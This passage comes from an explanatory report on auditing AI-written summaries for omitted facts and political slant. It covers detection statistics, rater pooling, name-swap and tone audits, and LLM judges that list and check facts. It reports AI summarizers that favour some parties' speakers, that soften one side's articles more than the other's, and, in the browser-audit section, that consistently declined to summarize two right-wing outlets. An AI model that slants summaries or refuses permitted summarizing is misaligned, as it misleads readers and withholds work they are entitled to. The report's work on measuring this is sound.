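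Liu, Krishna and Bologna each used three raters per item. A study needs several raters per item to measure agreement, or if the council plans to have several people check each summary in practice. But to estimate an average detection rate, it is usually better to spend the money on more summaries and more people, because three people's judgments of the same omission aren't independent. Several summaries of one report have a similar problem, so Fox and colleagues grouped all notes from the same consultation when they calculated margins of error.

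### Scoring detections and false alarms

Suppose two teams of raters each judge 100 flawed and 100 sound summaries.

| Team | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Difference | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 0.76 |
| B | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 0.51 |

Team B finds twice as many flawed summaries, but it also flags four times as many sound ones. Subtracting one rate from the other gives 20 points for both teams. A measure called d′ ("d-prime") separates them:

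d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, −0.52 for 30% and −1.28 for 10%. Team A's score is therefore −0.52 + 1.28 = 0.76. For team B, z is 0.25 for 60% and −0.25 for 40%, so its score is about 0.51. A team that can't tell flawed summaries from sound ones scores 0.

The formula assumes that every summary arouses some suspicion, that flawed ones arouse more on average, and that a rater flags a summary when suspicion exceeds a personal threshold. d′ measures how far apart the two averages are, regardless of the threshold. Under this model, if team A relaxed its threshold until it had B's 40% false-alarm rate, it would detect 69% of flawed summaries, compared with B's 60%. If team B became strict enough to have only 10% false alarms, its detection rate would fall to 22%,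 below A's 30%. By this measure, B is worse at telling flawed summaries from sound ones, and it detects more flawed ones because it flags more summaries overall.

Under the same assumptions, A would pick out the flawed summary in 70% of pairs, and B in 64%. A team's paired results can therefore look impressive even if it misses most flawed summaries when it sees them alone. The paired figure could be higher still for omissions, because the sound summary in each pair contains the missing fact.

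A test of this size is too small to give convincing evidence of a 0.25 advantage in d′. Team A's 30 detections out of 100 have a 95% interval of 22% to 40%. The difference in d′ has a margin of error of about 0.55, so B could easily be the better team. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true difference of 0.25, the tester would need about 1,000 flawed and 1,000 sound summaries per team.

The assumption about suspicion may also be wrong for omissions. Perhaps a rater either finds the missing fact or doesn't, and flags some of the remaining summaries by guessing. If team A finds the fact in 22% of flawed summaries and guesses on 10% of all remaining summaries, it will flag 30% of the flawed ones. To flag 60% of them, team B would have to find the fact in 33% and guess on 40% of all remaining summaries. On this model, the same four percentages make B the better team because it finds more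 of the missing facts.

The tester can avoid choosing between the models by asking raters to name what is missing. If 24 of team A's 30 correct flags name the planted fact but only 20 of team B's 60 do, A found more omissions and most of B's flags were hunches. Where raters can't name something specific, as with a general impression of slant, they can state how confident they are. The tester can then compare the teams at the same false-alarm rate without relying on a formula. Fox and colleagues report detection and false alarms separately. Anyone who publishes d′ should at least include both rates.

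### What an unflagged summary is worth

The test used equal numbers of flawed and sound summaries, but the numbers are rarely equal in real work. Suppose team A checks 1,000 of the council's AI summaries and 10% of them are flawed.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 810 | 880 |

Of the 880 summaries that team A passes, 70 are flawed, so a pass lowers the risk of a flaw only from 10% to 8%. Three in four of the team's flags are also wrong.

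Team B would pass 580 summaries, of which 40 (7%) would be flawed. Compared with A, it would catch 30 more flawed summaries and raise 270 more false alarms, or nine for each extra catch. If a false alarm takes someone five minutes to check against the report and a missed flaw could change a vote, the council may reasonably prefer team B despite its lower d′.

These calculations need an estimate of how common flaws are in real summaries, which the test with planted flaws can't supply. The tester can get one by carefully checking a random sample of real summaries against answer keys. Raters may also become less watchful when most summaries are sound, which would make their detection rate lower at work than in the test.

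### Pooling several raters

A study can miss fewer flaws by having three people like team A's raters check each summary and flagging it if any of them objects. If they work independently and each misses 70% of flawed summaries, all three will miss 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%, so they detect 66%. Using three raters also raises false alarms, because all three will pass a sound summary only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time, which leaves a false-alarm rate of 27%. Both rates are better than team B's. If 10% of summaries are flawed, the flawed share of those that all three raters pass falls to 5%.

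Requiring two of the three raters to agree on a flag lowers false alarms to 3%, but it also lowers detection to 22%, below that of a single rater. Majority voting discards any omission that only one rater noticed, so it suits disagreements of opinion better than searches for omissions. It is better to have each rater name the missing fact, then check each named fact against the source. This check is quick and removes most of the false alarms without losing the detections.

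The 66% depends on the raters missing different things. Suppose half of the planted omissions are easy, so that each rater catches 55% of them, and half are hard, so that each catches 5%. Each rater still catches 30% on average, but three raters together catch only 53% of all the omissions and 14% of the hard ones. A fourth rater of the same kind would help less than one with different knowledge. For the bus lane, a finance officer and a shopkeeper would probably miss fewer facts between them than two transport planners.

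### Estimating what everyone missed

When there is no complete answer key, the overlap between what two raters find roughly indicates how much they both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose two raters independently check a summary of a long report. One finds 12 omissions, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second rater found 6 of the first rater's 12, or half. If that rater also found half of all the omissions, the 10 on the second list imply a total of about 20:

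12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the raters found 16 different omissions out of an estimated 20, so about four remain. With numbers this small, the estimated total could easily be off by five or six. Someone should also confirm both lists before calculating it, because mistaken complaints distort the result. If two of the items that only the second rater listed aren't really omissions, the estimate should be 12 × 8 ÷ 6 = 16 instead of 20.

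Shared blind spots are a more serious problem, because they make the estimate too low. The method assumes that the omissions one rater found were no easier for the other to find than the rest. In practice, both raters tend to notice the obvious omissions, so their lists overlap more and the estimate falls. In an extreme case, if the summary also left out ten facts from an appendix that neither rater opened, their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 20, although the true total would be 30. A tester who suspects this can plant a few omissions of facts from the appendix. If neither rater finds any of them, the estimate covers only the part of the report that they read.

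## Testing for slant across many summaries

A rater with an answer key can show that a summary of the bus-lane report leaves out the overspend. Showing that the model tends to favour bus lanes takes more evidence, because a short summary can easily be lopsided by chance.

### What chance alone produces

Suppose a report has six arguments for a scheme and six against, and a summary has room for four. If a summarizer picked four at random, 135 of the 495 possible selections (27%) would have at least three arguments in favour. Another 27% would have at least three against, so more than half of the summaries would lean one way even though the selection was fair. All four arguments would be in favour 3% of the time. That is rare enough to justify a closer look, but a council that receives 200 such summaries a year should expect about six by chance.

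A slight preference shows up only in an average over many summaries. If arguments are chosen blindly, an average of two of the four arguments in each summary will be favourable, with a standard deviation of 0.85. Over 100 summaries, the standard error of that average is one tenth as large, or 0.085. If an auditor finds an average of 2.4, the excess of 0.4 is 4.7 standard errors, which would happen by chance less than twice in a million tries. Someone reading the summaries one by one would probably not notice, because ten summaries would contain about 24 favourable arguments and 16 unfavourable ones instead of 20 of each.

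The auditor needs about 36 summaries to have an 80% chance of detecting an excess of 0.4, and about 140 to have the same chance of detecting an excess of 0.2.

### When the arithmetic misleads

The calculation assumes that all twelve arguments are equally important. If the favourable arguments in these reports are stronger, a summarizer with good judgment should keep more than two of them.

The order of the arguments can also matter. Alessa and colleagues found that summaries resembled the beginning of a text slightly more (average similarity of 0.83 to 0.86) than the middle and end (0.82 to 0.84). If a council's reports always list benefits before costs, even this small difference pushes every summary toward the benefits. The auditor can check for this by having the model also summarize a copy of each report with the costs first.

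To check whether the arguments differ in importance, the auditor can ask people to summarize the same reports within the same word limit. If their summaries also keep 2.4 favourable arguments on average, the excess probably comes from the reports. The group should include supporters and opponents of the schemes, since people can be slanted too.

The calculation also assumes that the summaries are independent. Suppose the auditor collects ten summaries of each of ten reports, and the model includes the same arguments every time it summarizes a given report. The auditor then has only ten independent observations, and an average of 2.4 is just 1.5 standard errors above 2. The auditor would need to add more reports, because more summaries of the same ten would not add independent observations.

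Adding other models may not help much either. *What Matters to an LLM?* (2026) found that language models tend to treat similar information as important, especially when they come from the same family. If five models all keep too many favourable arguments, this may reflect a single shared tendency.

### Four methods and their baselines

Auditors have four main ways to look for slant. Each depends on a different idea of what a balanced summary would look like.

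| Method | What counts as balanced | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting whose points survive | Each side's share of the source, or equal shares | Slant by selection | Loaded wording; weak points chosen for one side |
| Swapping names or parties | The same treatment for the same text | Selection or wording that depends on a name | Any preference that doesn't depend on a name |
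| Comparing tone | The source's tone, or a neutral one | Slant by wording | Dropped facts, if the rest sounds neutral |
| Politically mixed panel | What people on both sides accept | Both kinds, if the panel has the source | Facts that neither side cares about |

### Counting whose points survive

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, grouped news articles by event, with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers in every group, and had 13 openly available models summarize each group. They measured balance in two ways. The first was the gap between the viewpoints that got the most and the least space in the summary. The second was how much the mix of viewpoints in the summary differed from the mix in the articles.

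The two scores can conflict. If six articles lean left, two are centrist and two lean right, a ten-sentence summary with the same 6–2–2 split matches its sources perfectly but has a gap of 40 percentage points by the equal-share standard. A reader who wants to know what the press said needs the 6–2–2 summary, but one who wants to hear each side's case may prefer equal shares. The auditor should choose a standard before seeing any results.

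Huang and colleagues found that the models gave centrist views too little space and partisan views too much. Mid-sized models were fairer than the largest ones. The measurements are rough because the team labelled each article by its publisher's reputation and each summary with a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. A right-leaning newspaper's neutral account of a vote therefore counted as a right-leaning source.

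For the comparison with the source mix, the team also treated the classifier's confidence as a proportion. If the classifier was 60% confident that a summary leaned left, the summary counted as 60% left-leaning, although confidence doesn't measure how far a summary leans. Running the same classifier on the source articles would help show how much of the imbalance comes from the measurement.

Even with the right baseline, a count can make the wrong summarizer look biased. Steen and Markert demonstrated this with two simple summarizing programs. One ignored gender but kept six sentences from articles about sport and only one from articles about family. The other deliberately picked the sentences with the most male words from sport articles and the most female words from family articles. On one collection of news, the program that ignored gender scored 0.14 for bias and the deliberately sexist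 one scored 0.10, even after the scores were adjusted for the share of men and women in the sources. The first program scored higher because it kept more sentences from sport articles, which mention far more men.

An auditor who counts points by party could make the same mistake. If one party talks mostly about costs and the model tends to keep figures, the summaries will give that party more space for reasons unrelated to its politics.

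Counts also don't measure how strong the arguments are. A summary that kept the three best arguments for a bus lane and the three weakest against it would look balanced by count.

### Who disappears from a parliamentary debate

Every point in a parliamentary debate has a named speaker, so an auditor can measure who gets left out of a summary. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) studied 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, summarized each debate in each of four ways, once from the original multilingual transcript and once from the official English translation, producing 2,000 summaries.

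Another model then extracted everything each summary attributed to a particular speaker. Software compared the extract with the original speech using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. Its recall is the share of the speech that reached the summary, so low recall indicates omission. Its precision is the share of the extract that the speech supports, so low precision indicates misrepresentation.

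The team tested the approach on an invented debate about spending money on doughnuts. When software compared the whole summary with the whole debate, a faithful summary scored 0.79 and one that left out a speaker scored 0.71. When it compared them speaker by speaker, the scores were 0.77 and 0.51. But a legitimate paraphrase scored 0.56, so a low score can also mean that the summary made the same points in different words.

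In the real debates, the order of speakers made a large difference. For Claude Sonnet 4's one-step summaries, the team's statistical model implies a score of 0.46 for the first speaker, 0.17 for one in the middle and 0.22 for the last. For GPT-5, the figures are 0.50, 0.42 and 0.40. The two smallest models left out many of the middle speakers. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't reliably change the pattern, but summarizing each speech separately and then combining the results reduced it.

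After adjusting for speaking order, Cunningham and colleagues also found that both Claude models covered speeches by left-of-centre groups more fully than other speeches. The difference was mainly in recall, meaning that the summaries left out more of what members of other groups said, rather than misquoting them more often. A smaller model, Phi-4, showed a similar slant, but only when it summarized each speech separately. Its one-step summaries left out too many speakers for the team to detect any difference between parties.

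These results take equal coverage of every speech as the baseline, but some speeches may deserve more space. A member who presents a proposal or speaks for a whole group may say more that matters than a colleague who adds a remark later. The comparison of parties adjusted for when people spoke, but not for their role, their language or the length of their speeches. Speakers of less widely used languages also got lower scores, so if left-of-centre members spoke English more often, language could explain part of the difference between parties.

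Human-written summaries of the same debates would be a better baseline. If people also gave left-of-centre speeches more space, the cause would more likely be the content of those speeches than the models' politics.

### Swapping the names

An auditor can control for unequal importance by changing only the names in a source. One copy of the bus lane report could credit the scheme to party A and another to party B. The copies are otherwise identical, so a consistent difference between their summaries must come from the party label. Models often summarize the same text differently each time, so the auditor also needs several summaries of each copy to see how much they vary when the names stay the same.

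Steen and Markert used this method on seven models that are now several generations old. They made 20 versions of each of 683 newswire articles, changing first names, titles and pronouns so that half of the people in every version were men and half were women. They then compared the odds that a summary would mention a man with the odds that it would mention a woman. A score of 0 means equal odds, and 0.5 means one gender's odds were 50% higher.

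The seven models scored between 0.00 and 0.04, so gender had almost no effect on whom they mentioned. Low scores could also mean that the test was insensitive, so the team told one of the models to focus on the women. Its score rose from 0.04 to 0.71, which shows that the test could detect a strong bias.

The swaps also showed that one older model's summaries described someone as the "first woman" or "first female" in a role 23 times but used "first man" only once. The articles differed only in names, titles and pronouns, so the distinction came from the model.

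In a 2023 study of political slant cited by Steen and Markert, Zhou and Tan swapped the names of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in news articles and found that summarizers treated the two versions differently. Swapping famous names can produce articles that contradict what a model learned in training. Some models in Steen and Markert's own test put the original name back into the summary, so a difference between summaries might come from this conflict rather than from political slant. To test party labels without this problem, an auditor can attach them to councillors who don't appear in the model's training data.

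A swap can't reveal a preference that applies to everyone. For example, a model that omits the costs from every report will omit them from both copies.

### Lost qualifiers in summaries of research

A model can also be slanted towards strong conclusions. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested ten models on 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles, producing 4,900 summaries. They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion: claims about a whole group with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective"; results in the present tense, which seem to apply beyond the people in the study; and recommendations for action.

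Of the 100 original medical abstracts, which served as the baseline, 20% contained a broad conclusion. The table shows the percentage of summaries of those abstracts that did, for four of the models, first with a simple request and then with a request to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
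| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for three of the four, but the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at the least random output setting than at a more typical one.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of the full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts didn't use broad conclusions reliably more often than the articles did. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. The paper's abstract calls this "nearly five times more likely", which overstates it because odds grow faster than percentages. For example, ChatGPT-4o's 65% is 3.25 times the abstracts' 20%, but the odds are 7.4 times as high. The comparison with experts also left out the Claude models, which had done relatively well on the abstracts.

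The main objection is that these counts measure habits of wording rather than misleading content. In the blog post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch gives the example of a summary that changes "participants reported lower anxiety after the intervention" to "the intervention reduces anxiety". This is an overgeneralization by Peters and Chin-Yee's definition, even if most readers of the study would draw the same conclusion. Grawitch points out that abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, and that researchers often go further in the discussion section.

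Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this, saying that broad conclusions can be justified and that they didn't check whether the ones in their sample were. 54% of the 200 original abstracts contained a broad conclusion.

The objection is strongest for changes of tense and weaker for lost quantities, which were the most common change in the study. If a paper reports that 23% of patients had a side effect and the summary says that "patients" had it, the reader can't tell what share of patients had it. The expert summaries also suggest that summarizing doesn't have to produce broad conclusions, although Grawitch considers writing for doctors unusually cautious.

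Researchers could settle the matter by scoring the three kinds of change separately and asking specialists which examples would mislead a reader. This is worth trying because Serra-Garcia found that a missing qualifier changed what readers learned.

The results may also be out of date, since the newest models in the study are from early 2025. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own paper with two later models and didn't reliably get the same generalizations. But that was an informal test on a single paper.

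### Comparing the tone of news articles and their summaries

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) tested the summary features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. In February and March 2026, the researchers collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political articles from 15 US news outlets, five each from the left, centre and right.

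The reported average accuracy was 82.8%. GPT-5.5 measured this by splitting each summary into sentences and checking each one against the article. The article contradicted 2.5% of the sentences and neither confirmed nor ruled out another 14.7%. Most of these problems were small, such as attributing a remark to two people when only one had made it. In a sample of 880 sentences, a human annotator found nine that were entirely made up.

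GPT-5.5's labels matched human labels for 94% of that sample. Labelling every sentence as supported would have matched about 81%, which makes the 94% less impressive, but the model still seems to have been a reasonable judge of whether an article supported a sentence.

Like other sentence-by-sentence checks, however, this one can't detect omissions. Summary B of the bus-lane report would score 100%.

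To measure political slant, Xia and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate each article and each summary separately on a scale from far left to far right. The paper reports that, on average, 30.8% of slanted articles received more neutral summaries, while 5.3% of neutral articles received slanted ones. The paper's headline figure of 2.6% appears to be the average of leftward and rightward changes, rather than their total. Because changes toward and away from neutral partly cancel out, the overall shares show only the net change.

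| Texts | Left-leaning | Neutral | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 21.2% | 60.8% | 18.0% |
| Edge summaries | 15.8% | 74.8% | 9.4% |
| Chrome summaries | 16.7% | 67.9% | 15.5% |
| Comet summaries | 19.4% | 62.7% | 17.9% |

Edge made a clear difference, but Comet's summaries leaned right almost exactly as often as the articles did, and left only slightly less often.

Labelling errors may also have inflated the 30.8%. GPT-5.2's labels matched a human annotator's on 80% of a sample of 25 articles and their 75 summaries. If the model mistakenly labelled a neutral article as slanted but labelled its summary correctly, the pair would count as a reduction in bias. Such errors affect the overall shares less, provided the model makes similar mistakes on articles and summaries.

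The choice of baseline matters here too. Xia and colleagues count a more neutral summary as an improvement, but a faithful summary of an opinion piece should convey the opinion. Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and only 34% of left-leaning ones. This is an improvement for both groups when judged against a neutral tone, but it means Edge summarized right-leaning articles less faithfully than left-leaning ones.

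The articles themselves could explain part of such a difference. The team read a sample of 20 and found that praise for a party often depended on positive framing, which a summary easily loses, while criticism tended to be part of the article's substance. But Edge also introduced its summaries as "neutral" more often for pro-Republican articles (6.6%) than for pro-Democratic ones (1.9%). The team concludes that Edge may be biased towards toning down pro-Republican content.

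### Could the browser audit detect dropped facts?

The audit could detect some dropped facts, but only indirectly. GPT-5.2's instructions mentioned missing perspectives as a possible sign of bias, but it was given one text at a time. Like a reader who has only the summary, it couldn't compare the summary with the article. A browser could drop an article's strongest evidence against a policy, report the rest in a flat tone and be credited with reducing bias.

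The clearest evidence of dropped facts comes from the summaries that became more negative. Xia and colleagues examined 159 neutral articles for which all three browsers had produced negative summaries. The summaries had condensed the criticism and mostly left out the context that softened it. The tone measure flagged these cases because the omissions made the text sound harsher. It would have missed omissions that left the tone neutral, and the audit didn't track which facts the summaries kept.

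The team also had to exclude two right-wing outlets, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, because the browsers consistently declined to summarize their pages. The audit's averages therefore don't include these refusals, which are an extreme form of selection.

An earlier paper, *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024), analysed summaries of 20,344 US news articles on five divisive issues. It found that several models' summaries consistently shifted towards the Democrats, most of all on gun control. In the browser audit, by contrast, summaries of articles about guns shifted to the right, while those about abortion and immigration shifted to the left. The two studies used different models, articles and measures, so each result could be correct for the material studied. An auditor should therefore report results by topic, because opposite shifts can cancel out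 in an average.

### Using a politically mixed panel

Human judges can notice missing context that a sentence-by-sentence check would not catch. Xia and colleagues say their accuracy results are better than earlier manual audits had suggested, including *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Those audits found that chatbots could introduce factual errors, distort their sources and fail to attribute information correctly. But the chatbots had to find and combine sources to answer questions about the news, while each browser Xia and colleagues tested had a single article open. A chatbot's answer may lack context because the chatbot never found the right article, which is a different failure from leaving the context out of a summary.

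An auditor testing for political slant needs judges from both sides. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked users to judge slant in chatbots' answers, though not in summaries.

Suppose we ask supporters and opponents of the bus lane to rate summaries from −2 (slanted against the lane) to +2 (slanted in its favour), with the original report open. Each group sees a fair summary of one report and a slanted summary of another.

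| Panel | Fair summary | Slanted summary |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Opponents | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Average, both groups weighted equally | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Average, 80 supporters and 20 opponents | −0.24 | +0.26 |

Both groups rate the slanted summary as half a point more favourable to the lane than the fair one. If the two groups get equal weight, the fair summary averages 0 and the other is identified as slanted. If the ratings of 80 supporters and 20 opponents are simply averaged together, the two summaries appear about equally slanted, in opposite directions. The auditor should therefore average the ratings within each group, then give the groups equal weight.

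Even then, a score of zero shows only that the two groups' complaints balance. A panel of supporters and opponents who all drive or take the bus may not notice that a summary leaves out how the lane affected people in wheelchairs. The auditor can reduce that risk by recruiting people whom the scheme affects in different ways and asking everyone to name missing facts as well as give a rating. The auditor can then count how many of those facts favour each side.

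## Using language models to find omissions

Checking a summary of a long report for omissions takes people hours, and a language model reads much faster. Models do badly when they are simply given the source and the summary and asked whether anything important is missing. They do better if they first list the facts in the source and then look for each one in the summary, but this method still missed most omissions in the most detailed test so far.

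### Notes with one known error

Fox and colleagues ran that test and designed the method they recommend. Sebastian Fox works at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI output. The team has released its prompts and most of its data, and the judges that did badly include one that Composo uses in its own work.

The team needed notes that were known to lack a particular fact, so it built 500 pairs of clinical notes. The two notes in a pair describe the same consultation and differ by one error. In 298 pairs the flawed note lacks a fact, and in the other 202 it contains an added or altered statement.

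The team took its answer key from the transcripts because clinicians' own notes had turned out to be unreliable. A model that saw only the transcript listed the facts that a complete note had to contain, with a short quotation for each. In three further checks, models looked for facts that the transcript didn't support, facts that didn't matter and facts that must have come from somewhere else. On consultations that the team had written itself, three of the 30 lists failed the checks, and the rest contained 646 of the 650 facts the writers had recorded. On real recordings, the first version of the instructions produced faulty lists for 19 of 57 consultations, partly because the model turned garbled audio into confident statements. After several revisions, only four failed.

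Two models from different families graded each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral, using a rubric, and the team took the lower grade when the models disagreed. A clinician from outside the study later applied the same rubric to 12 errors from the team's audit of commercial scribes. Nine of the grades matched, and the other three were one step apart.

Because notes often repeat themselves, the team sorted the omissions by how much of the fact survived:

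- In 150 notes, nothing survived.
- In 86, a fragment remained, such as part of the original sentence or a closely related remark next to it.
- In 57, the note still stated the fact in full somewhere else. For example, the examination section might no longer record a finding that the doctor's assessment still relies on.

These add up to 293 because the team excluded five pairs whose consultations it had used in earlier experiments. Complete removals failed the team's checks more often than partial ones (44% versus 25%), so a test with only complete removals would be cleaner but less like real notes.

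### Asking whether anything is missing

Fox and colleagues compared eight judge designs, all using the same GPT-family model without extended reasoning. The designs varied in whether the judge checked faithfulness alone or completeness as well, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times.

When the judges scored both notes in a pair, they scored the flawed note lower than the sound one in 79% to 94% of cases if the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% if it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. The lowest omission results are weaker evidence against the judges because half of the designs did not cover completeness, and a judge that checks only faithfulness would not be expected to mark down an omission. But even with the four designs that did cover completeness, the range was only 54% to 63%.

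Results on single notes were worse. The yes-or-no judges that checked completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the sound ones. The judges that gave scores rarely flagged anything. The best of them caught 8.3% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the sound notes.

Most changes to the question made the judges flag more or fewer notes without making them much better at telling notes with omissions from notes without them. Adding completeness to the instructions raised both detection and false alarms, and replacing yes-or-no answers with scores lowered both. Asking eight times improved the ranking of pairs by only about four percentage points on average. The judges gave the same verdict on the same note 93% of the time, so asking again usually didn't correct a mistake.

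The instructions for Composo's own judge said that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line made no useful difference, but telling the judge to report omissions raised the share it detected from 13.1% to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%.

The team also used software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. In one search, the selected prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the 20 consultations used to choose it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones. Anyone who tunes a prompt on a small set of summaries could be misled in the same way.

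These failures depend partly on the model. When the team ran two of the eight designs with a Gemini-family judge, both still detected additions and alterations much better than omissions. But one of them caught about 20% of the omissions on single notes with at most 3.6% false alarms, which none of the GPT designs had done. The Gemini judge could not run without some extended reasoning, which may explain part of the difference. Newer models may do better.

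### Why models overlook gaps

Fox and colleagues say the open question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check. They draw on an experiment outside medicine, *AbsenceBench* (2025), in which Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. They then gave 14 models both versions and asked for the missing lines. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged 71.2 out of 100 on a score that penalizes both missed lines and false reports. No model scored above 40 on the code changes.

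Three of the models were far better at identifying added lines than removed ones. For added lines, they scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code. Their scores for removed lines were 56.9% lower on average.

Fu and colleagues suggest that these models miss omissions because of attention, the mechanism they use to compute how relevant each piece of a text is to the others. Attention can process an added line, but it can't process a line that isn't there. To test this, the team marked each removal with text such as "missing line", and scores rose by 35.7% on average.

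This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also tells the model where to look. A person comparing two long poems would find the missing lines faster with markers too. The comparison with additions may also exaggerate how hard omissions are to find. The added lines came from Harry Potter, which would stand out in a poem and even more in computer code. Adding lines from the same poet would have been a fairer test. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier.

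Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, offer a simpler explanation, which applies to any reviewer. They studied answer keys written by models. A reviewer can see a wrong entry on the page, but has to think of a missing entry before challenging it. In their experiment, models detected planted wrong entries six to seven times as often as planted omissions. Subtracting the false alarms that the models raised on correct keys reduced the contrast, giving detection scores of 0.30 for wrong entries and 0.09 for omissions. The omission score was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

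The team also found that models were better at judging whether a single word fit a rule than at listing every word that did. It gave them a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models scored between 0.60 and 0.77, depending on their size, when asked about one word at a time, and between 0.26 and 0.48 when asked to write out all the words that fit. A perfect score is 1.

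That weakness doesn't seem to be a fixed limit. When GPT-5.1 had time to reason, the gap between judging and listing fell from 0.26 to 0.01. But double letters are easy to define, and there is no comparable rule for deciding which facts a councillor needs.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

Fox and colleagues found two methods that worked better, and both replace the open question with many narrow ones. In the first, a model lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 on average, without seeing the note. A separate step removes duplicates and unsupported items and grades the rest by importance. The model then checks the note for each fact, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

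The other method fits the same procedure into a single prompt. The model lists the facts, checks them and scores the note, and any note that scores below 10 is flagged. The prompt-rewriting software wrote this prompt, which did badly until the team gave the model room to reason.

| Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | What a flag contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question, yes or no, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | A verdict |
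| Open question, scored, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact and its importance |
| Single list-and-check prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score |

For omissions of critical facts, detection rose to 39.7% with separate steps and 58.9% with the single prompt. The single prompt also costs less, about 5 cents a note compared with 45 cents. But it only flags a note for the rater to reread, while the separate steps give the rater something to look up, such as a missing drug allergy.

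Having a list of facts explains only part of the improvement. When the team added the list to an ordinary judge's prompt but still asked for one overall score, the share of omission pairs it ranked correctly rose from 57% to 63%. Judging each fact separately raised it to 79%. With more time to reason, the ordinary judge also improved, but it reached only 67%.

How the system combines the verdicts also affects how many omissions it catches. Sound notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and flawed notes 92.9%, a small difference because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the percentage. Flagging notes whose percentage fell below a cut-off caught 7.6% of the omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Flagging notes missing at least one critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same verdicts and the same false-alarm rate.

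Neither method could detect the omission of a fact that the note still stated in full elsewhere. The separate steps flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt flagged four (7%), about the same as its false-alarm rate. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection, the remaining statement was under a different heading, so a doctor who reads only one section could miss it, even if the note as a whole is arguably complete. This failure matters less for a short summary that people read from start to finish.

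A drawback of listing and checking is that a note with every required fact plus an invented one will pass. The separate steps were worse than any of the eight ordinary designs at ranking notes with added or altered content, so they need a faithfulness check alongside them. The single prompt didn't have this problem.

### Could the test favour the method?

Fox and colleagues built the test by listing facts from transcripts, and the method they recommend also lists facts, so it might score well only because it resembles the test. They answer that a deliberately simple version, with different prompts and a different model to extract the facts, ranked pairs about as well. A physician on the team also reviewed ten notes on which the separate steps and the best ordinary judge gave different verdicts. The physician didn't know which method had produced which verdict, and agreed with the one from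 the separate steps every time. Both results are some evidence that the method works, but the physician is one of the paper's authors, and nobody outside the team has judged the methods' output.

The methods were much less precise on real notes. The team tested them on 174 commercial scribe notes with no confirmed error and 87 with a confirmed omission. The separate steps flagged 51.7% of the notes with omissions and 22.4% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of those false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier audit was too strict to confirm. With a new cut-off, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of the others.

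A council therefore can't take its cut-off from a published study. It needs a set of its own summaries that people have already checked against the source. The content of the flags was more reliable. The separate steps flagged 45 notes with confirmed omissions, and in 34 of them the flag named the same fact as the audit, based on a rough comparison of wording.

### Learning from past summaries

Both methods use a model to determine what is important. *OmitEHR*, a system from Stanford, instead learns this from summaries written by clinicians. Its developers used the records of 5,000 hospital stays, containing 2.9 million sentences, and had a model label which sentences the clinician's summary reflected. They then trained a smaller model to predict those labels. For a new AI-written summary, the system picks the 100 sentences in the patient's record that it predicts a clinician would be most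 likely to include, and a language model checks which of them the summary leaves out.

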